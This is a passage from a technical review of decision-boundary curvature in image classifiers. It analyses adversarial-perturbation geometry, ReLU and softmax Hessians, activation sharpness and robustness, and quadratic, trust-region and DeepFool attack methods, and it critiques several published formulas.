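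The plots and ratios support the narrower conclusion that boundaries are nearly flat in typical directions. Random planes and subspaces are likely to miss a few strongly curved directions, and the law can hold even if such directions exist.

### A few curved directions, shared between images

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the principal curvatures of two networks' decision boundaries at the points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The curvature was close to zero in most directions, but strongly positive or negative in a few.

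The curved directions were also similar across images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and extracted 200 shared directions. For one of the networks, they then checked 1,000 other images and found that the boundary near them was also strongly curved along the leading shared directions.

The 200-dimensional subspace contains much more of the worst-case perturbations than a random subspace would. A random perturbation should have a fraction √(200/3,072), or about 0.25, of its length in the subspace, which matches the measured value. Worst-case perturbations had 0.64 of their length there for one network and 0.60 for the other. If the boundary were flat, an attacker confined to this subspace would need a perturbation about 1.6 times the worst-case length, compared with 3.9 times in a random subspace of the same size. Random noise within the subspace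 also flipped many more labels than noise of the same length perpendicular to it.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) interprets the curved directions as the features by which a network recognises classes. Moving an image either way along a positively curved direction raised the target class's score until it exceeded those of the other classes. Along flat directions, the scores of all classes stayed nearly constant over a wide range, so a flat boundary in those directions mostly means that the network is insensitive to them.

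Shared curvature can also let one perturbation change the labels of many images. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) consider images that all lie at distance 1 from the decision boundary. They assume that, within an m-dimensional subspace, the boundary curves around most of these images with curvature of at least κ. They prove that a single perturbation of length about κ^(−1/2) + κ^(−1)/√m then changes most of the labels, and that random vectors from the subspace serve as such perturbations.

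The local formula gives a similar result. If a perturbation is tangent to the boundary and the boundary wraps around the image, they meet when t²κ/2 = D, or t = √(2D/κ). A linear model would predict no flip in this direction at any distance. The theorem assumes that the boundary stays inside a disk of radius 1/κ over the whole length of the perturbation, so it does not rely on the Hessian at a single point, which may describe only a narrow strip.

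### Fifty perpendicular directions

Fawzi and colleagues used subspaces that were random or shared between images. Paiton and colleagues instead built a separate subspace for each image from directions in which the boundary is as close as possible. They searched for the shortest perturbation that flips the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They found 50 directions for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, both for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and for one trained adversarially with l2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The search is approximate, so the true distances to the boundary may be shorter.

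The next table shows how many of the 100 images had changed predicted label within a given l2 length, along the first and the tenth direction. The counts come from the reported accuracies, divided by each network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Length | Ordinary training, first direction | Ordinary training, tenth | Adversarial training, first | Adversarial training, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
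| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary several times further from the images. In both networks, the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few directions. In the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 or less along the tenth direction still changed the classification of 89 of the images.

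Flat boundaries cannot easily produce this pattern. With a single flat boundary, the first direction would be its normal, and every perpendicular direction would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. With ten classes, each image has at most nine flat boundaries with rival classes, and an exact search would cover all their normals within nine directions. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions for every image. An inexact search could explain some of the extra directions, because it leaves part of a normal for later directions to cover. Otherwise, the boundary has to bend or approach the image in several separate places.

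They also sampled 100 random directions inside each subspace to see what happens between the 50 axes. In most cases the boundary stayed fairly close between the axes, but in some it extended much further out, and this was more common in the ordinary network. They counted only boundary points with valid pixel values. They found such points in at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one, so the distances do not cover all directions equally.

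These results are evidence against an early suggestion that adversarial examples are rare, isolated points. They also limit what can be learned from only the nearest point where the label changes. A defence that removed one vulnerable direction from an ordinary network would leave many others in which a perturbation almost as small would still change the label.

### Curvature in networks with smooth units

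To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 networks with ELU units, because a ReLU network has no usable Hessian (see "ReLU networks, whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere"). The ELU is linear for positive inputs and exponential for negative ones, where its second derivative is nonzero. For each of 50 images, they computed principal curvatures at the boundary points in the image's first ten directions.

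The boundary itself was flatter after adversarial training, so the flattening that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw in the loss is not just a change in the scale or steepness of F. A smaller check on WideResNets, with ten images and eight directions, gave largely consistent results.

Curvature was much more extreme in the subspaces of nearby directions than in random subspaces. This is consistent with a boundary that curves strongly in a few directions, since a random subspace averages them with thousands of nearly flat ones. It also helps explain why the √(d/m) law can work so well in random subspaces while attacks benefit from curvature elsewhere.

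The curvature also varied along the boundary. Boundary points between an image and its adversarial example had larger mean curvature than points between two ordinary test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, but more so close to the images. Measuring halfway between two test images would therefore understate the curvature that an attack encounters.

### What negative mean curvature means

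In the ordinary network, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative. As in the formula for κ above, negative curvature means that the boundary bulges towards the image, and positive curvature means that it wraps around the image. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary "bowing inward towards" the image, which could describe either shape. But they also state that a nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the image. By the inequality κ ≤ 1/D, that limit applies only to a boundary that wraps around the image.

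On this reading, the boundary of an ordinarily trained network bulges towards the image on average, so most sideways movement takes the image further from the boundary. Random noise would then need to be slightly longer than the √d law predicts to cross it, which agrees with the small excess in the 2016 ratios for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The network is still vulnerable despite its negative mean curvature, because the mean covers about 3,000 directions and an attacker can use the few in which the boundary wraps around the image.

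The 2017 measurements of Fawzi and colleagues support the same conclusion, though their paper is inconsistent about the sign of the curvature. The text reports negative mean curvature near unaltered images, but a table reports positive mean curvature for 97% of them in one network and 94% in the other. The paper's method for detecting adversarial examples supports the text. It subtracts the predicted class's logit from the rival's, so that wrapping counts as positive, and it treats low values as a sign of an unaltered image.

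The method works because a small adversarial perturbation moves the image just across the decision boundary. The boundary bulges towards the original image but curves around the perturbed one, so the sign of the curvature changes. On ImageNet, this test detected more than 95% of small perturbations for one network, but it became less accurate for larger perturbations, where the local curvature was no longer informative.

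Part of the negative bias may come from measuring curvature at the nearest boundary point. No principal curvature there can exceed 1/D, which is about 10 for a typical image in the ordinary network, but negative curvatures have no such limit. A boundary with no overall tendency to curve either way could therefore look negatively curved at nearest points. Comparing these points with others at the same distance, chosen without regard to whether they are nearest, would separate the effect of the measuring point from any overall tendency of the boundary.

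### The dispute over earlier curvature formulas

Paiton and colleagues claim that several earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, including the one from Poole and colleagues. Their main evidence is a test on spheres. They use F(x) = x·x in n dimensions, whose surface at radius r has n − 1 principal curvatures, each equal to 1/r up to sign. They report each formula's average error over three values of n and three radii. The table shows four of these combinations.

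| Dimension n | Radius r | Error reported for Poole and colleagues | 1/(n·r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

All nine reported errors equal 1/(n·r) because of one extra eigenvalue. The matrix of Poole and colleagues has n eigenvalues. On the sphere, n − 1 of them are exactly 1/r, and the other is zero because the projection removes the normal direction. Treating that zero as an estimate of a curvature of 1/r gives an error of 1/r, which averages to 1/(n·r) over all n eigenvalues.

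Poole and colleagues count only n − 1 eigenvalues as curvatures, so their formula passes the test once the zero is left out. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge averaging all the values each formula returned. Their derivation also gives the same expression for tangent directions, the Hessian of F divided by the length of its gradient, with a minus sign. For a CIFAR-10 network, mistakenly including the zero would change the mean curvature by only one part in 3,072.

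Poole and colleagues mistakenly say that positive curvature means the surface bends towards the gradient. On a sphere, their formula gives +1/r, but the surface bends away from its outward-pointing gradient.

The criticism is justified for another version of the formula, which Fawzi and colleagues printed in 2017 and Moosavi-Dezfooli repeated in a 2019 thesis. To remove the normal direction, one subtracts g gᵀ/‖g‖² from the identity matrix, where g is the gradient. The printed version omits the division by ‖g‖², so it works only if the gradient has length 1. On a sphere of radius 1, the gradient has length 2, and the eigenvalue along the normal is 9 instead of 0. Fawzi and colleagues define the principal curvatures as the nonzero eigenvalues, so the 9 would count as one. On less symmetric surfaces, the leftover normal part also mixes with the tangent directions and distorts their curvatures.

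Even so, the test overstates this formula's error. In two dimensions at radius 1, the printed formula has an average error of 4, while Paiton and colleagues report 24. All nine of their figures match a different calculation that subtracts the number ‖g‖² from every entry of the identity matrix, which suggests a programming error in the comparison. The missing division may be only a printing error in the 2017 paper, which reports computing curvatures with the direct formula, v·H·v divided by the gradient's length. That formula is correct for tangent directions.

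The replacement formula of Paiton and colleagues describes the boundary as a height above the other n − 1 coordinates and differentiates that height twice. As printed, it also has an error, a wrong index in one of the mixed second derivatives. The sphere test cannot reveal the error because all mixed second derivatives of x·x are zero. The formula does not settle the sign of the curvature either. It gives +1/r at the top of a sphere and −1/r at the bottom, unless the program also tracks which side the image is on. Paiton and colleagues report that their code was also accurate on other known functions, so the index error may be only in the printed equation.

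## ReLU networks, whose Hessian is zero almost everywhere

A ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Its decision function can still bend considerably along an adversarial perturbation, because its slope changes abruptly at some points, which the Hessian at a single point does not capture. Several studies report nonzero curvature for ReLU networks, but much of it comes from the softmax in the loss.

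### The Hessian as a sum over hidden units

Singla and Feizi derived the input Hessian of a logit for networks whose layers multiply by fixed weights, add biases and apply an activation function σ to each result. F is a difference of two logits, so the formula carries over to it. For each hidden unit k, let z_k be the unit's input, b_k the gradient of z_k with respect to the image, and a_k the rate at which F changes with the unit's output. Then

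H = Σ a_k · σ″(z_k) · b_k b_kᵀ

where the sum runs over all hidden units in all layers. Multiplying by weights and adding biases are linear operations, so they have no second derivative of their own, and every term carries the activation's second derivative σ″. One pass forward through the network gives the b_k and one pass backward gives the a_k. Convolutions fit the formula too, since they also multiply by fixed weights.

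Unit k adds curvature to F only along b_k. In the four-unit network, b_k is (0, ±4) for the second pair of units, so they add curvature only along x₂. Upper bounds on the same terms give proven bounds on curvature (see "Certificates from bounds on the Hessian").

The ReLU, max(0, z), has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it is undefined. The surfaces where some unit's input is zero divide the space of images into regions. Inside each region no unit switches on or off, so the decision function F is linear and its Hessian H is zero. On the surfaces, H is undefined. The second-order Taylor model of F around any point inside a region is therefore the same as the first-order model.

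The linear model is sometimes sufficient. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) compares the distance from an image to the edge of its linear region with the distance to the nearest point where the region's linear function gives the predicted class and a rival class equal scores. If the tie is nearer, the linear model gives the exact nearest point where the label changes. If the edge is nearer, the label cannot change before the edge, but the linear model guarantees nothing beyond it.

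### How creases bend the function

Consider a ReLU decision function along one direction, at distance r from the image:

F(r) = 4 − r − max(0, r − 0.5) − max(0, r − 1.5) − max(0, r − 2.5)

The slope of F starts at −1 and becomes steeper by 1 at each crease. F reaches zero at r = 2, half the distance the linear model predicts. Between 0 and 3, F stays within 0.125 of the parabola 4 − r − ½r², whose second derivative is −1. Over that distance F bends about as much as the parabola, although the second derivative of F is zero everywhere except at the three creases.

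The next table puts finite-difference measurements of the second derivative, taken from r = 0, into the quadratic model.

| Step h | Creases crossed | Measured second derivative | Predicted flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.4 | 1 | −0.71 | 2.23 |
| 1.6 | 2 | −1.25 | 1.85 |
| 2.0 | 2 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

The measured curvature is zero when the step is too short to reach a crease, and far too large in magnitude when a short step happens to cross one. For example, a step of 0.02 from r = 0.49 gives −50. The measurement becomes steadier as the step crosses more creases, which is one argument for the long step in CURE (see "Adversarial training and the curvature of the loss").

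The same happens in an image network. When a path crosses the crease of unit k, that unit switches on or off and the gradient of F jumps by ±a_k·b_k. A finite-difference Hessian adds up the jumps along its step and divides by the step's length.

### How many creases a perturbation crosses

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the linear pieces on the line from an all-black image to a CIFAR-10 test image and found on average 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 in three networks of increasing size. A typical CIFAR-10 image is at an l2 distance of about 30 from black. If the boundaries between pieces are evenly spread along the line, a perturbation of length 0.5 crosses roughly 40 to 230 of them. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 budget has length 1.74 and crosses roughly 150 to 820. These are rough estimates, since boundaries may be denser or sparser near real images, but they suggest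 that a whole attack is unlikely to stay inside one linear piece.

Attack directions tend to have somewhat more creases than random ones, though there are many exceptions. One comparison measured the ratio of linear pieces per unit length towards an FGSM example to those in a random direction. In an ordinary network, the median ratio across images was 1.36, and the middle half of the images had ratios from 0.99 to 1.76. The median was 1.22 after PGD training and 0.98 after DiffAI training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the adversarial loss.

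Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, treat each ReLU as a switch and argue that a small perturbation flips relatively few of them, so the gradient stays nearly the same. Even several hundred flips can be a small share, since 600 flips in a network with 60,000 units would be 1%. For networks with random weights, *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) similarly proves that one short step along the gradient flips the sign of the output, because the function is very close to linear at that scale, even though the gradient can change abruptly where a ReLU switches.

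The proof in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* requires the gradient to change by no more than a third. Trained networks seem to be much less linear than that. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at each image with the gradients in the other linear pieces between the image and its FGSM example, weighting each piece by its length, and found an average error above 250%. This error is stronger evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples than the number of pieces they counted.

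Even so, an error of 250% in the gradient need not produce a similar error in the flip distance. The change in F along a path equals the path's length times the average slope in its direction, and the other 3,071 components of the gradient can vary without affecting it. The average can also be estimated without sampling every piece. On the lines from black, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed 137 to 269 evenly spaced gradients to estimate each pixel's contribution to within 5%, or one gradient for every 19 to 52 pieces. A local model can therefore leave out most individual creases if its average slope is accurate, but the gradient at the image alone is often a poor estimate of that average.

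Robust networks have fewer linear regions near the data. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces on the same lines after PGD or DiffAI training, and left open whether the lower density causes robustness or results from it. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced an earlier finding that when training continues long after training error is close to zero, the number of linear regions near the data drops sharply and robustness improves at the same time.

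Patel and Montúfar's measure of density, the local complexity, is closely related to the Hessian formula. They add small random noise to the biases and compute the expected area of crease per unit of volume around the data. The result is approximately a sum over units of the length of b_k times the probability density of unit k switching at that input. This density takes the place of σ″, as if the noise had smoothed each ReLU. But the local complexity omits the factor a_k and only checks whether the unit affects the output at all, so a crease where F barely changes slope counts as much as one where it turns sharply. They prove that the local complexity limits the total variation of the network's output over the data, which connects it to robustness, although it does not measure flip distance.

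### The curvature that the softmax adds

The cross-entropy loss is curved even if every logit is linear. It equals log Σ exp(z_j) − z_y, where z_j is now the logit of class j and y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − e, where p lists the class probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again gives the Hessian diag(p) − p pᵀ, which has p_j(1 − p_j) on the diagonal and −p_i p_j elsewhere.

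Now let J be the Jacobian of the logits, which has one row for each class, holding the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image. By the chain rule, for any network,

Hessian of the loss = Jᵀ(diag(p) − p pᵀ)J + Σ (p_j − e_j)·(Hessian of z_j)

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, the second part of the loss's Hessian is zero, and the rest is the formula of Singla and colleagues. This formula does not contain the label, so the Hessian is the same whichever class is correct.

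This Hessian is never negative in any direction. Let s_j be the slope of logit j along a direction d. Then

d·H·d = Σ p_j s_j² − (Σ p_j s_j)²

which is the variance of the slopes, weighted by the class probabilities, and a variance cannot be negative. A ReLU network's loss therefore curves upward or not at all within a region, whatever F does further out.

The input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has rank at most the number of classes minus one. Raising all logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities p unchanged, so the loss's Hessian with respect to the logits, diag(p) − p pᵀ, has an eigenvalue of zero. For CIFAR-10, at most 9 of the input Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues can be nonzero. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) had already proved that the input Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and that its rank is about the number of classes.

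The variance formula also shows why the Hessian vanishes as the predicted class's probability, q, approaches 1. The variance is at most 1 − q times the largest squared difference between that class's slope and any other class's slope. If the slopes stay the same, this bound becomes a hundred times smaller as q goes from 0.99 to 0.9999.

The curvature term of the loss is not negligible at confident images, because the loss gradient shrinks as fast as the curvature does. With two classes, a linear F and a margin of m, the curvature term is q·m/2 times the gradient term at the distance where F reaches zero. At a margin of 10, it is almost five times as large.

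Singla and colleagues studied whether curvature changes saliency maps, which show the pixels that most influence a prediction. They proved that for a confident prediction with many equally unlikely rivals, the loss Hessian has approximately rank one and its main eigenvector is almost parallel to the loss gradient. This follows from the loss's Hessian with respect to the logits, diag(p) − p pᵀ, where p is the vector of class probabilities. With n equally likely rivals and a predicted-class probability of q, this matrix's largest eigenvalue is (n + 1)·q times each of the other nonzero ones. For a confident prediction, that is about 10 times for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times for ImageNet. On 1,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50's first-order and second-order maps were nearly the same when confidence was high and differed considerably when it was low.

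### Loss curvature reported as curvature of F

In a ReLU network, the exact loss Hessian depends only on J, the slopes of the logits at the image, and p, the network's confidence. It contains no information about the creases further out, so low curvature computed by automatic differentiation doesn't show whether F bends before the classification flips.

Differences in confidence alone can produce large differences in this curvature. Suppose two networks with two classes each have a linear F with the same gradient, but at some image one has a margin of 2 and the other a margin of 8. The loss curvature of the first is 313 times that of the second, although F has no curvature in either.

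Finite-step measurements of the loss, such as those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, mix softmax curvature with the effect of creases. If the step stays inside one region, the change in the loss gradient is Jᵀ times the change in p. For CIFAR-10, these changes span at most nine dimensions, and their component along the step is never negative. Negative curvature, or more than nine eigenvalues clearly different from zero, is therefore a sign that the step crossed creases. Taking the difference of two gradients of F itself is simpler and removes the softmax.

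### Smooth activations and the best amount of curvature

With a smooth activation, the Hessian of F is no longer zero, and the exact quadratic model differs from the linear one. The most common choices differ in how sharply they bend:

- Softplus has a largest second derivative of 0.25.
- Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), reaches 0.5.
- GELU, z times the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, reaches about 0.80.
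- ELU reaches 1, but its second derivative drops abruptly to zero at z = 0.

Because of that drop, the Hessian of an ELU network is not Lipschitz continuous across a switching point, so the remainder bound L·r³/6 does not apply there. The Hessian still measures curvature at a point.

All four values lie below the range of 4 to 10 in which Yu, Su and Zhu found adversarially trained networks most robust. They tested softplus and Swish with adjustable sharpness, and a third activation with a more complicated shape. At the same sharpness, the three activations gave quite different accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255. When accuracy was plotted against the largest second derivative, the three curves almost coincided below about 15. The table compares activations in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

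| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Softplus, sharpness 28 | 7 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Swish, sharpness 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

The gain over GELU is about three percentage points. Yu, Su and Zhu trained each setting once, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. The largest second derivative isn't the only thing that matters, because ELU and GELU have similar values but differ by 8.6 points.

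Networks whose softplus or Swish units differ in sharpness can represent exactly the same functions, because making a unit ten times sharper has no effect if one also divides its incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplies its outgoing weights by ten. This qualifies the paper's explanation for the lower end of the range, that too little curvature limits what the network can represent. The benefit of more curvature must come from which functions training finds, which depends on the starting weights and any penalty on large weights. This fits the paper's observation that accuracy on unaltered images also fell when the largest second derivative was below 4, even in ordinary training.

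To explain the upper end, they point to the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. They derived how σ″ enters its diagonal for a network with one output and a squared loss, then measured the size of that diagonal in classifiers trained without adversarial examples. The diagonal was smallest in the range where robustness peaked. They did not measure the Hessian with respect to the input, which also contains σ″ but multiplied by different factors, so their result is only indirect evidence about the local model around an image.

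The best settings are, if anything, unfavourable to a quadratic model built at one point. Softplus with sharpness 28 has a second derivative above half its maximum only for inputs within 0.063 of zero. If a unit's inputs follow a standard normal distribution, as they do with batch normalisation at the start of training, about 5% of them fall in that range, compared with 92% for the corresponding range of ordinary softplus. The Hessian at an image then comes mainly from about 5% of the units. Most of the curvature on the way to a misclassification comes from units whose inputs are still outside the range at the image, much as in a ReLU network.

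Replacing a trained network's ReLUs with a smooth activation gives it a nonzero Hessian but can sharply reduce its accuracy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, tried such replacements on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. A sharper softplus would change the network less but make the quadratic model worse, as in the four-unit network.

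### Vision transformers

A vision transformer's logits can have a nonzero Hessian even if all its activation functions are ReLUs, because attention combines image patches by multiplying one quantity computed from the image by another. Singla and Feizi's formula assumes fixed weights between layers, so it does not cover attention.

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared a ReLU version of ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, with the ResNet-50. They searched near each image for the perturbation that most changed the direction of the gradient of the log-probability, with a penalty for changing the log-probabilities themselves. Their score runs from 0 to about 2. After ordinary training, it averaged 0.11 for the transformer and 0.61 for the ResNet-50. These averages correspond to turns of about 6 and 36 degrees if one ignores the penalty. Training with a larger learning rate lowered the scores to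 0.07 and 0.10.

The score leaves out changes in the gradient's length, so it is not an eigenvalue of the Hessian. This is partly an advantage for studying F, because when only two classes have appreciable probability, the softmax changes only the length of the log-probability gradient, and any change in its direction must come from F. The comparison suggests that this transformer's gradient changes direction less near an image than the ResNet-50's, at least for networks trained from scratch on a small dataset.

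The ResNet-50's score may be too low. Mehrpanah and colleagues use log-probabilities partly because these have nonzero second derivatives in ReLU networks, so a gradient search can run without replacing the activations. Inside a linear region, however, those second derivatives come entirely from the softmax, so they contain no information about where the region ends or how much the gradient will change at the boundary.

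## Searching for the nearest label flip with a quadratic model

A smooth network's Hessian can have thousands of nonzero eigenvalues of both signs, so the shortcut used for the four-unit network no longer works. The general method computes the quadratic model's minimum within a distance r of the image, then searches for the r at which that minimum reaches zero.

### The lowest point within a ball

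The task is to minimise g·d + ½ d·H·d over all perturbations d of l2 length at most r. A perturbation d solves it exactly when some number μ ≥ 0 satisfies

(H + μI)d = −g

where I is the identity matrix, H + μI has no negative eigenvalue, and μ is zero unless d has the full length r.

These conditions are sufficient because adding ½μ‖d‖² to the model gives a convex function, and the equation places d at its minimum. If μ is positive, d has length r, so the added term is no larger for any other perturbation in the ball. The model therefore cannot be lower there than at d. Without the eigenvalue condition, the equation would also hold at some points on the sphere that are not minima.

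Along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k, the solution has the component −g_k/(λ_k + μ), where g_k is the gradient's component. Every component shrinks as μ rises above the negative of the lowest eigenvalue, so bisection can find the μ that gives a step of length r. A large μ gives a short step almost directly opposite the gradient, and lowering μ lengthens the step and turns it towards the directions of strongest downward curvature. The nearest predicted flip satisfies the same equation, so it can be found by lowering μ until the model's value at the step reaches zero.

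The l-infinity norm has no such shortcut. Its ball is a box, and minimising a quadratic with negative eigenvalues over a box is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

### When the gradient misses the lowest eigenvector

The search for μ fails if the gradient has no component along the lowest eigenvector, as in the four-unit network. The gradient at the origin is (−1, 0), and the lowest eigenvalue, −8, has its eigenvector along x₂. The eigenvalue condition requires μ ≥ 8. For every μ above 8, the equation gives the step (1/μ, 0), which is shorter than 1/8, so the search cannot reach a longer step.

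For a larger ball, the solution uses μ = 8. H + μI then has an eigenvalue of zero, so the equation fixes x₁ at 1/8 and leaves x₂ free. Setting x₂ = ±√(r² − 1/64) gives a step of length r. At r = 0.484 this gives (0.125, ±0.468), the two flips that the quadratic model predicts at margin 1.

A gradient component is unlikely to be exactly zero in a trained network, but a very small one causes similar trouble. If the input moves to x₂ = 0.01, the gradient's x₂ component is −0.08, and a step of length 0.484 requires μ = 8.17. H + μI then has eigenvalues of about 8.17 and 0.17, so a small error in μ changes the step considerably.

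### Products instead of the whole matrix

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 numbers, so the Hessian H of the decision function with respect to the image has 22.7 billion entries and takes about 91 gigabytes at four bytes each. Most methods avoid storing H by computing only its products Hz with chosen vectors z. For a fixed z, the dot product of the gradient with z is a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the image gives Hz exactly. In *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022) count one forward and one backward pass for such a product. For the full matrix, they count one of each for every number in the image.

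The Lanczos algorithm starts from g and repeatedly multiplies by H to build a Krylov subspace, the space spanned by g, Hg, H²g and so on. Restricted to m of these dimensions, H becomes an m-by-m matrix, which is small enough that the ball problem can be solved directly.

This method misses the important direction, x₂, in the four-unit network. Hg is zero there, so the subspace contains only the x₁ axis and Lanczos returns the linear model's step. A single product of H with a random vector z instead gives (0, −8z₂), which lies along the x₂ axis.

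### The agreement ratio

A quadratic model always has a lowest point in the ball, whether or not the network behaves like the model there. Trust-region methods check this after each step by computing

ratio = actual change in F ÷ change predicted by the model

A ratio near 1 means that the model was accurate at the end of the step. In *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) multiply the radius by a fixed factor if the ratio exceeds 0.9, divide it by that factor if the ratio is below 0.5, and otherwise leave it unchanged. They then build a new model at the new point. Their algorithm keeps every step, whereas standard trust-region methods undo a step if its ratio is very low.

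In the four-unit network, the ratio at the quadratic model's lowest point stays above 0.9 up to a radius of 0.47 and falls below 0.5 at 1.59. The next table shows the results of applying the trust-region rule at margin 8, with a starting radius of 0.5 and a factor of 2. At this margin, a single quadratic model predicted the flip at 1.41 instead of 2.28.

| Step | Radius | Predicted fall in F | Actual fall | Ratio | F afterwards |
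|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 7.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 0.92 | 5.22 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4.26 | 4.08 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

According to the quadratic model at the third point, the boundary is 0.28 away. The last step ends 2.28 from the origin, which matches, to two decimal places, the true distance from the origin to the nearest point on the boundary.

The ratio tests the model only at the end of the step, so a good ratio does not rule out a closer flip in a direction the search never tried.

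### DeepFool and the trust-region attack of 2018

Each DeepFool step, −F·g/‖g‖², goes all the way to the linear model's boundary, so it can be far too long if the gradient at the start is misleading. At margin 8, starting from x₂ = 0.01, the first step is 7.97 long. It flips the label and ends the search at 3.5 times the distance to the nearest label flip.

Limiting the step length removes most of this error without any Hessian. From the same start, five gradient steps of length 0.5 and a shorter sixth reach the boundary at a point 2.50 from the origin. Linearising F again at that point and finding the nearest point to the origin on the new linear boundary gives the correct distance, 2.28, using seven gradients in total.

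Most of Yao and colleagues' results come from a first-order attack of this kind. They expand the logit of the correct class minus that of one chosen rival, and leave out the Hessian for ReLU networks. They report perturbations up to 3.9 times smaller than DeepFool's, but the largest ratio in their tables is 3.7. That ratio compares the largest perturbation each attack needed on any image, for one ImageNet network. Average l2 perturbations towards the nearest class were only 1.1 to 1.3 times smaller. The attack's perturbations were close in size to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a first-order search that balances perturbation size against a penalty on the logits. It ran up to 37.5 times faster than Carlini–Wagner.

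They tested the second-order version on two CIFAR-10 networks with Swish units, using exact Hessian-vector products and Lanczos. After the same number of steps, it was slightly stronger than the first-order version, by at most 1.7 percentage points. But each second-order step takes more computation, about as much as two first-order steps even if it needed only one Hessian-vector product. The next table rearranges their figures for the convolutional network on that one-product assumption, which favours the second-order attack.

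| Cost in gradient evaluations | Accuracy left by first-order attack | Accuracy left by second-order attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.2% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 1.3% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.8% |

The first-order attack is clearly stronger than the second-order one when both use the same amount of computation. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the second-order attack is computationally intensive. They compared their first-order attack with an iterated FGSM but did not run PGD.

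### Three later designs

The search for adversarial examples has used curvature from the start. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients. *Foolbox* (2017), a library of attacks, included their routine and one based on sequential quadratic programming. Three designs from 2020 to 2022 relied more heavily on the Hessian.

| Method | Function expanded | Hessian | PGD comparison at equal cost |
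|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region, Yao and colleagues | Correct logit minus one rival's | Exact, through products; omitted for ReLU networks | No PGD |
| TEAM, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Usually one class's logit or probability | Exact full matrix; replaced in a faster variant | No |
| Krylov subspace, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022) | Cross-entropy loss | Finite-difference products | No |
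| Sequential quadratic programming, Beuzeville and colleagues | All class scores | Exact full matrix, in the last steps only | No PGD |

In *TEAM*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues build one quadratic model at the original image and enlarge the ball until the label changes, without recomputing the model. They regard their solution as approximate because the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. This is too cautious for an l2 ball, because the condition on μ identifies the model's exact minimum. The approximation comes from using the quadratic model in place of the network.

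The faster variant replaces the Hessian with g gᵀ, where g is the gradient. This matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, with eigenvector g, so any step computed from it is along the gradient. With the usual generalised inverse, the step is exactly DeepFool's formula applied to a single score and contains no curvature information.

TEAM's untargeted perturbations on CIFAR-10 had an average l2 length of 0.29. An earlier version of the paper gives 1.63 for PGD, but PGD had a fixed budget of 8/255 per pixel, and using all of it gives a length of 1.74. PGD does not explicitly minimise the size of the perturbation, as *PDPGD* (2021) points out, so the comparison mostly reflects the budget. The DeepFool results changed between versions of the paper, from an average length of 0.16 with 81% success to 0.9 with nearly 100% success, so they are a poor basis for comparison.

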